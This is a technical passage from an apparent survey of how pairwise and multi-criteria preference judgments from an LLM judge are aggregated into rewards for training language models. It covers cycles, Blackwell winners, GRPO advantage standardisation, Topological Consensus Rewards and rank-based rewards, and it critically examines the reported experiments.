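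The minimax theorem no longer holds when there are several criteria, so it matters which player commits first. Suppose response A always wins on accuracy, response B always wins on liveliness, and an adversary picks the criterion after seeing both players' policies. A tie counts as half a win. If our opponent commits first, we can copy its policy and win half the time on both criteria. If we commit first, our best choice is to write each response half the time. The opponent then always writes A and the adversary picks accuracy. We tie when we write A and lose when we write B, so our win rate is only 25%. David Blackwell studied games with several payoffs in 1956, which is where the paper's title comes from. A model in self-play always wins exactly half the time on every criterion, so its win rate doesn't measure how well it would do against a challenger that specializes in one of them.

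A *Blackwell winner* is the policy with the best result when both the opponent and the criterion are as unfavourable as possible. Finding the worst opponent among all language models is impractical, and such a strong adversary might make every policy look equally bad. The paper therefore penalizes the opponent for moving away from a reference model and calls the solution the *Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner*. The penalty makes it possible to solve for the opponent directly. On criterion $k$, the policy's value for one prompt is

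$$V_k(\pi) = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{-P_k(\pi \succ y')/\kappa}\right],$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. With a large $\kappa$, this is the average win rate against the reference model's responses. With a small $\kappa$, it approaches the win rate against the toughest of them. Because the worst mixture of criteria always turns out to be a single criterion, we only need to calculate $V_k$ for each one and take the lowest.

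The training algorithm, PROSPER, repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. Sample a few responses from the current model and a few from the reference model. The experiments used two of each to estimate the values.
2. Have the judge compare them on each checklist item separately.
3. Calculate $V_k$ for every item and select the item where the current model does worst.
4. Give each response a reward equal to its weighted win rate on that item against the reference responses. A reference response $y'$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-P_k(\pi \succ y')/\kappa}$, so those that beat the current model count most.
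5. Update the model so that changes in log-probability match the differences in reward.

The opponent exists only as these weights, so there is no second model to train. The paper proves that if the update in step 5 is accurate, at least one policy produced during training comes close to the best possible value.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on prompts that each had their own checklist, with Qwen3-14B as the judge. GPT-5-mini evaluated the results.

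| Method | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 37.1 | 20.6 | 24.1 |
| Weighted total of checklist scores | 42.5 | 41.4 | 22.8 | 26.2 |
| One verdict on the whole checklist | 44.2 | 55.3 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| Worst item, plain reference opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 25.1 | 34.8 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 26.0 | 35.8 |

PROSPER has the highest score in every column. It raised the 7B model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 25.3 to 37.6, slightly below the 38.2 of the version with one verdict. The 7B model's average on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.7.

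These gains don't come mainly from handling cycles. Replacing the adversarial opponent with the plain reference model lowers the scores by only 0.9 to 4.2 points, even though that version compares each response with a fixed opponent and so ignores cycles. Choosing the weakest criterion matters more in three of the four columns, so the scores are stronger evidence for training on that criterion than for the game. The comparison with the weighted total is also confounded, because the weighted total's judge scored responses separately instead of in pairs. The paper gives no error bars for these scores.

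### When randomizing is a mistake

If a cycle is only noise, a lottery gives weight to worse responses. Suppose the judge truly prefers A to C by 60–40, and its other preferences are as in Example 2. A then beats both rivals, but about one in six sets of ten calls would show C ahead of A. If we trust the table and use the lottery from Example 2, the mixture wins only 42% of comparisons with A, whereas always writing A would win 50%.

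The opposite mistake does similar harm. If the cycle is real and we always write A, we win 40% of the time against C, compared with 50% for the lottery. The lottery raises our win rate against the toughest opponent by 10 points if the cycle is real and lowers it by 8 if it isn't. So it is the better choice when the cycle is at least about 44% likely to be real, and extra calls on the weakest pair can help show whether it is.

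Noise can do more harm than this in training. When Swamy and colleagues flipped a share of the preference labels at random, self-play did about as well as a reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They attribute the worse results to the reward model's ability to average out the errors.

Lotteries can also change abruptly. If we add one ABC ranking to Example 2, C still has a 45% share. If we add three, A leads C by 7 to 6 and the lottery gives A a 100% share, while C's win rate falls only from 0.45 to 0.35. Fixed scores can jump as well. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people who together prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$, $y_1$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_2$. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, $y_1$ has the highest Bradley–Terry score. If they make up 36%, 32% and 32%, $y_2$ does. The lottery's shares change only slightly, from 35%, 35% and 30% to 32%,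 32% and 36%. The lottery is therefore stable inside a clear cycle but can jump when the cycle is about to break, whereas the highest-scoring response can change whenever the top two scores are close. Self-play softens the jumps because it takes small steps over many groups instead of solving for the lottery of a single group.

Near-duplicates cause a related problem. If we add an exact copy of A to Example 2, C overtakes B on win rate, 0.50 to 0.43, because C now beats two responses instead of one. In the lottery, A and its copy share A's original 40%. But Halpern and colleagues point out that almost-exact copies can change a lottery. If the judge prefers the copy to A by even the smallest margin, the copy gets the full 40% and A gets nothing. This makes little difference to what users read, but it would matter if we used the lottery's probabilities as rewards.

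Finally, game-based training requires more judging. A reward model can score a single response, but self-play has to compare each response with at least one other, and old comparisons become less useful as the policy changes. This adds little work if the judge already compares every group.

A theoretical result gives a reason to collect win rates instead of a single ranking per group. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees only a ranking of its options each round. If the rankings reflect the options' current values, no method can guarantee that the learner eventually does as well as the best fixed option, even with only two options, because a ranking doesn't show the size of the differences. A guarantee becomes possible if the values change slowly enough. In self-play, a response's value is its win rate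 against a policy that changes in small steps, so training may well meet this condition.

### How much average utility can training lose?

A lottery guarantees at least half the wins, but that isn't the same as giving people responses they value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility each kind of training can lose. In their model, every user assigns each response a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. Each user therefore follows Bradley–Terry, but different users have different utilities. At $\beta = 5$, a user prefers a perfect response to a worthless one more than 99% of the time. The *distortion* of a method is the worst case, over all possible populations, of

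$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any policy could reach}}{\text{average utility of the policy that the method finds}}.$$

A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. The table gives the results for large $\beta$ and unlimited comparisons.

| Method | No limit on how far the policy moves | Policy must stay near a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward, then training | Between about $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Grows exponentially with $\beta$, or has no bound |
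| Nash learning (maximal lottery) | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Best possible for any method | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

The last row holds when each user makes one comparison. Different populations can then produce identical data, so no method can always find the best policy. At $\beta = 5$, the bound is about 2.5, which means even the best method may reach only 39% of the achievable average.

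The last column shows the larger difference and is closer to real training, because developers usually keep the model near its starting point. Nash learning keeps its guarantee for any reference model and any limit on how far the policy may move. Score-based training loses that guarantee, and its loss is unbounded if the two responses in each comparison aren't sampled independently. Direct Preference Optimization has the same problem because it is equivalent to using a Bradley–Terry reward in this analysis.

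For a judge, the "users" would be the different criteria or points of view behind its rankings. If the rankings differ only because of Bradley–Terry random error, there is just one user, so a Bradley–Terry fit recovers that user's utilities and score-based training has a distortion of 1. The results concern worst cases and don't show how often large losses occur. A low distortion also doesn't mean that the lottery picks the best response. In Example 1, the lottery gives A all the weight, but the same ten rankings can occur when A has the lowest average utility of the three.

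## From aggregate to training signal, and what training runs show

GRPO standardises the aggregate within each group before training on it. This makes some aggregation rules interchangeable and can turn a slight difference in the judge's rankings into a large update.

### Six rules, one set of rankings

| Rule | Example 1: A, B, C | Example 2: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | +0.46, +0.93, −1.39 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
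| Bradley–Terry | +0.47, +0.92, −1.39 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Rank Centrality | +0.59, +0.82, −1.41 | +1.35, −0.32, −1.03 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.19, +1.12, −1.31 | +1.09, +0.23, −1.33 |
| Kemeny order, evenly spaced | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Number of majority wins (Copeland) | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0, 0, 0 |

In Example 1, Bradley–Terry and the win rate give almost the same rewards, because standardising removes the difference in scale. The rewards differ more when one response wins nearly all its comparisons, or when responses face different opponents. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) prefers Bradley–Terry to the win rate because it compares each candidate solution with only four random others, so candidates face different opponents.

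The choice between score rules and majority rules still affects the training signal. Under the Kemeny order, B gets no reinforcement because its reward equals the group's average. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that GRPO reinforces only responses above the average, so a ranking error can push the model in the wrong direction.

### Near ties get full-size updates

Standardising gives the win rates in Example 2 (0.55, 0.50 and 0.45) the same advantages as 1, 0.5 and 0. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses these two sets of numbers to argue against dividing by the standard deviation.

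With the formula used here, the squared advantages in a group of $K$ add up to $K$, unless all the rewards are equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives the same result for a slightly different standard deviation. In its example, seven of eight responses have equal rewards and the eighth has a higher one. Whatever the size of the difference, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35, just as if the eighth were the only correct answer in the group.

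To see how small the gaps in Example 2 are, we can compare them with those from a judge that ranks at random. Over $N$ rankings of $K$ responses, each win rate would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{K+1}{12N(K-1)}},$$

which is 0.13 for three responses and ten rankings. The spread in Example 2 is only 0.04, so random rankings would usually produce larger gaps.

Dividing by a small standard deviation makes the gradient noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the resulting error that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound.

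Random errors partly cancel over many groups, but a small systematic bias doesn't. If the judge slightly prefers longer answers, length will decide many near ties, and each will produce a full-size update in favour of length. This problem probably gets worse late in training, when the model's responses are more alike.

### Keeping the margin

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes three popular algorithms by what they do with the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO uses it to select which groups contribute to training.

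Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of groups, so that a group with small gaps gets a small update. A third is to shrink the advantages according to how much of the spread could be random error. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the win rates in the group, and let $v$ be the average sampling variance of a win rate, estimated from how much each response's result varies between rankings. We then multiply the advantages by

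$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{v}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

In Example 1, $v = 0.013$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.047$, so $\lambda = 0.71$. In Example 2, $v = 0.018$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.002$, so $\lambda = 0$ and the group has no effect.

| Treatment of the win rates | Example 1: A, B, C | Example 2: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's own spread | +0.46, +0.93, −1.39 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| No division | +0.10, +0.20, −0.30 | +0.05, 0, −0.05 |
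| Divide by the spread of both groups together | +0.64, +1.29, −1.93 | +0.32, 0, −0.32 |
| Shrink by the estimated noise | +0.33, +0.66, −0.99 | 0, 0, 0 |

Shrinkage uses repeated rankings to estimate $v$, which can't be estimated from a single ranking. It corrects only for random error. A bias that recurs on every call increases the spread without increasing $v$, so the formula treats it as real quality.

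We could also skip uncertain groups. Counting majority wins does this for Example 2, but the cutoff is abrupt. If one of the three CAB rankings were ABC instead, A and C would tie 5–5, and the majority-win advantages of A, B and C would jump from zero to +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

None of this helps if the aggregate has already lost the margins, as the Kemeny order has.

Training runs give mixed evidence on whether to divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* found that rewards rose faster and peaked higher without this division. But it also multiplied the undivided advantages by 6, which makes updates larger than the standard ones whenever the group's standard deviation is above one sixth. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the different step size.

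*AlphaBet* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, although its rewards don't come from a judge. The team trained a model to forecast events and rewarded accurate probabilities using one of two scoring rules. Runs that differed only in whether rewards were divided by their standard deviation were about equally accurate at picking the most likely outcome. But with the division, the probabilities became steadily worse under both rules because the model grew overconfident. Standardising distorted the information in the size of the rewards but mostly preserved their order.

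Yang and colleagues used both GRPO and Dr. GRPO to train models on a judge's separate scores. The judge gave either one overall score or a score for each rubric item.

| Judge's scores | Training epochs | GRPO (divides) | Dr. GRPO (doesn't) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1 | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| One overall score | 2 | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Rubric items | 1 | 42.8 | 37.0 |
| Rubric items | 2 | 41.2 | 37.5 |

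Dividing did better in three of the four comparisons and much worse in the fourth. These results are inconclusive because each comes from a single run and Dr. GRPO also changes how training accounts for response length.

### The rest of the group changes the reward

A response's advantage also depends on which other responses the model happened to write. Suppose we add an exact copy of C to Example 1. B beats the copy every time, so B's win rate rises from 0.70 to 0.80. A beats the copy 60% of the time, so A's win rate stays at 0.60.

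| Responses in the group | Win-rate advantages of A, B, C | Majority-win advantages of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.46, +0.93, −1.39 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | +0.47, +1.41, −0.94 | +1.41, +0.47, −0.94 |

Under the majority rule, the extra weak response leaves the order unchanged, but it still raises B's advantage from zero to +0.47 by lowering the group's average. A rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives would preserve the order of A and B, but the size of their updates could still change.

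The effect can be large even when the rewards are simply right or wrong. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers a group of $G$ correct answers, all with a reward of 1, to which we add $k$ wrong answers with a reward of 0. With its version of the standard deviation, each correct answer then gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}}.$$

With eight correct answers in a group, the advantage of each is 0 if there are no wrong answers, 0.33 if there is one and 0.97 if there are eight. The correct answers are the same in each case, and the paper argues that a larger advantage doesn't in itself improve performance.

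Some dependence on the group is intended, since a win rate measures how a response compares with what the model currently writes. Larger groups reduce the part of this dependence that is due to chance. But relative rewards can't show whether the model is improving, because with ties counted as half-wins, the average win rate in every group is 0.5 however good the responses are. Yang and colleagues therefore used their reward curves only to check that the calculation was working, and measured progress with a separate evaluation.

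### The objective that GRPO implies

If training continues long enough, what does all this standardising aim for? Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, answer this by looking for a stationary policy, one that GRPO's update would leave unchanged. GRPO normally includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model. If $\bar{A}(y)$ is the average advantage of response $y$ in groups sampled from the stationary policy $\pi$, then

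$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \bar{A}(y)/\beta}.$$

Ordinary training from human feedback instead multiplies the reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward. The formulas differ in shape, but the main difference is that GRPO uses an advantage, which depends on the group and on how we standardise rewards.

In a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse gets −1, whatever the gap between their rewards. If each reward is a single verdict from the judge, the objective is the probability of winning a comparison, which is also the payoff in Nash learning. In very large groups, the objective becomes the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

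Their formulas show what happens to a small preference. Suppose the model can write two kinds of response, A and B, and the reference model writes each half the time. The table shows how often the stationary policy writes A when $\beta = 0.04$, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a widely used training library.

| Reward | Judge prefers A 60–40 | Judge prefers A 51–49 |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, groups of two | 91% | 62% |
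| Majority of very many verdicts, groups of two | 98% | 98% |
| Exact win rate, very large groups, with division | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Exact win rate, very large groups, no division | 84% | 56% |

Suppose the judge usually prefers response A to response B. With one noisy verdict per pair, A sometimes loses, so its average reward still depends on how strongly the judge prefers it. If we average enough verdicts to establish the majority, A always gets +1 and the strength no longer matters. Better measurement therefore makes training follow a 51–49 preference as strongly as a unanimous one. That may be fine if the small preference reflects quality, but it is a problem if it reflects a bias.

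These results describe stationary policies, and actual runs may stop long before reaching one. The analysis also ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each update. But the result points the same way as the examples, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the strength of the preference and leaves only its direction.

### Topological Consensus Rewards, step by step

Liu and colleagues developed a rule specifically for converting a judge's cyclic verdicts into GRPO rewards. Their *Topological Consensus Rewards* (TCR) method works as follows:

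1. The judge compares every pair of responses. Each decided comparison becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie produces no arrow.
2. The program builds an order. Among the responses it hasn't yet placed, it moves any without losses to the front and any without wins to the back. If there are none of either, it takes the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses and places it next from the front.
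3. It deletes every arrow that points against this order, which breaks all the cycles.
4. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. GRPO then standardises these rewards as usual.

The second and third steps approximate the Kemeny rule. In the paper's illustration, the comparisons among five responses fit the order ABCDE except that E beats B, and the method deletes that one comparison.

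| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins minus losses, all arrows | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Wins minus losses, without E's win over B | 4 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Advantage, all arrows | +1.83 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Advantage, TCR | +1.63 | +0.41 | 0 | −0.82 | −1.22 |

This separates B from C and D from E. The result depends on a tie-break, though, because once A is at the front, B and C have the same surplus among the four that remain. If the program takes B first, it deletes one arrow, as in the illustration, but if it takes C first, it deletes two and never produces the order ABCDE.

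A cycle of three is the extreme case. If we reduce Example 2 to its majority verdicts, all three responses have one win and one loss. Whichever response the program takes first gets an advantage of +1.22, and the one that beat it gets −1.22. Scoring each response by wins minus losses would give all three zero, which seems the better reward when the verdicts give no reason to prefer any of them.

Liu and colleagues justify deleting arrows with simulations of 8 to 12 responses, in which 85% of the deleted arrows were errors, compared with 20% of all arrows. The method is less reliable in small groups. With three responses and independent errors, where each verdict is correct with probability $p$, an arrow chosen at random from a cycle is wrong with probability

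$$\frac{p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 2}{3} = \frac{2-p}{3},$$

because a share $p$ of cycles contain one error and the rest contain two. At $p = 0.8$ this is 40%, so the deleted verdict is more likely to be right than wrong.

When a group has no cycles, TCR deletes nothing and the reward is wins minus losses. After standardising, this reward is identical to HodgeRank's and to the win rate with ties counted as half-wins. TCR can therefore change the rewards only in groups with a cycle. In the benchmark tests of this judge and prompt, 6.7% of groups of four had a cycle, though the share may be higher in training.

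### The head-to-head test

Liu and colleagues compared the rules by training Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 real user requests, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They ran each method five times with different random seeds and used GPT-4.1 to evaluate the results on Arena-Hard.

| Rule | Arena-Hard score, with standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 ± 0.8 |
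| Reverse a random arrow in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Plackett–Luce | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Delete a random arrow in each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR comes first, but its lead over HodgeRank is only 0.4 points, well within one standard deviation. Its lead over the win rate is 1.3 points, and with five runs each, a simple t-test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.09 before correcting for the number of methods compared.

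A second experiment, which repeated the training with four judge prompts, strengthens the case against the win rate. TCR led by 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points, an average of 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.3 if the runs are independent. However, one of the four prompts was also used in the main test, and in what appears to be the same setting, both methods scored about a point lower than before, with 50.6 for the win rate and 51.8 for TCR. A separate batch of runs can therefore shift a score by nearly as much as the difference between the two methods. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and a different training algorithm, TCR led by only 0.6 points on Arena-Hard and trailed very slightly on a writing benchmark.

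The cause of any real gain is unclear, because HodgeRank also beat the win rate by 0.9 points without deleting anything. In the printed algorithm, HodgeRank scores a tie as zero, halfway between a win and a loss. If the win-rate baseline counts ties as half-wins, the two rewards produce identical advantages and the 0.9-point gap is due to chance. If the baseline counts only wins, a tie counts as a loss for both responses, and the gap may reflect the different handling of ties. The paper doesn't specify which rule the baseline used.

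In a small group, counting a tie as half a win rather than as nothing can change the advantages a lot. Suppose A ties with B and C, and B beats C. With half-wins, the advantages of A, B and C are 0, +1.22 and −1.22. If only wins count, they are −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71, so training discourages A as strongly as C. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) avoids this by giving each side 0.5 for a tie and adding up each response's results, which produces the same advantages as win rates that count ties as half-wins. Running this version alongside TCR would show whether the gain comes from removing cycles or only from counting ties properly.

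The low score for Rank Centrality needs a different explanation. Its random walk should move from losers to winners, but the algorithm printed in the paper moves from winners to losers. It sets the entry in row $i$, column $j$ to 1 if $i$ beats $j$, then uses row $i$ to set the probabilities of moving from $i$. If A beats B and both beat C, the walk spends 18% of its time on A, 27% on B and 55% on C, so C, the worst response, gets the highest reward.

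The training code may not contain this error. A model trained to write worse answers should fall below its starting point, but the overall score rose slightly, from 49.1 to 49.9. The separate scores are mixed evidence, since creative writing fell from 55.3 to 49.8 while mathematics rose from 45.0 to 50.0, the best of any method. Until someone checks the code, this result isn't good evidence against Rank Centrality.

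The Plackett–Luce result has a problem too. The printed algorithm actually fits Bradley–Terry to pairs, sets the strength of a response without wins to zero, and then takes its logarithm, which is minus infinity. In a group without cycles or ties, the last response never wins, so this will happen constantly. A working program must replace the infinity with a finite number. If that number is very low, the last of eight responses gets an advantage near −2.65 and the other seven get about +0.38 each, so nearly all the information about which is best is lost. The test is therefore weak evidence about a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce fit with a sensible prior.

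What the judge was asked to do mattered more than which of the better rules was used. Scoring each response separately gave 48.4, ranking the whole group in one call gave 49.4, and using win rates from pairwise comparisons gave 51.6. TCR added 1.3 points to the win-rate result.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Other teams keep the source of the scores fixed and train on the order alone. Niu and colleagues tested this with their *Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards* (RLRR) framework. Without an answer key, they use the evenly spaced rewards described earlier. When the task has a checkable answer, they combine correctness with rank:

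$$r_i = c_i + \tau \tanh\left(\frac{m}{\rho_i} - 1\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\rho_i$ is the response's rank, $m$ is the lowest rank, and $\tau = 0.1$ keeps the bonus too small to outweigh correctness.

If all eight answers in a group are correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\tau$. The advantages run from +1.12 for the first response to −1.58 for the last, and they would be the same if $\tau$ were 0.001. This would strongly discourage some correct answers, so RLRR also raises any correct answer's advantage that is below −0.001 to −0.001, and caps a wrong answer's advantage at +0.001. In the all-correct group, RLRR therefore reinforces the top four answers and leaves the others almost unchanged.

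The bonus barely distinguishes the best answers. Its values for first and second place differ by only 0.0005 before standardising, while those for seventh and eighth differ by 0.014. Evenly spaced rewards would separate the top answers more clearly.

For open-ended writing, Niu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the raw scores from two existing reward models, then on ranks derived from the same scores.

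| Source of the reward | Raw scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| URM reward model | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| New model trained to rank responses together | – | 81.3 |

In the first two rows, only the conversion changes, and the gain is 0.8 to 1.6 points. Ranks help if a reward model's scores are unstable, because a single extreme score can no longer inflate the standard deviation and shrink the differences among the other responses. The table gives no error bars, so it is hard to know how reliable these gains are. The much larger gain in the last row comes from a new reward model that reads several responses side by side, so it isn't evidence for the conversion rule.

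Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, also replaced a reward model's scores with ranks but did not standardise them. The best response gets an advantage of +2, the worst −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. The team trained three sizes of Qwen3 to write summaries and chat replies, with eight responses per prompt, and had GPT-5 compare the results with those of ordinary GRPO.

The rank-trained models won most comparisons, but usually by a small margin. At the end of training, their win rate averaged 54% across the three sizes, two tasks and three sampling temperatures. The paper also reports that they reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

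Part of that speed may come from larger updates. The average squared advantage in GRPO is 1, while in GOPO it is

$$\frac{4(K+1)}{3(K-1)},$$

or 1.71 for groups of eight. The typical advantage is therefore 31% larger, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the model away from its starting point faster. If they had standardised the ranks, the advantages would have run from +1.53 to −1.53 and the updates would have been comparable in size. A GRPO run with a 31% higher learning rate would be another fair comparison.
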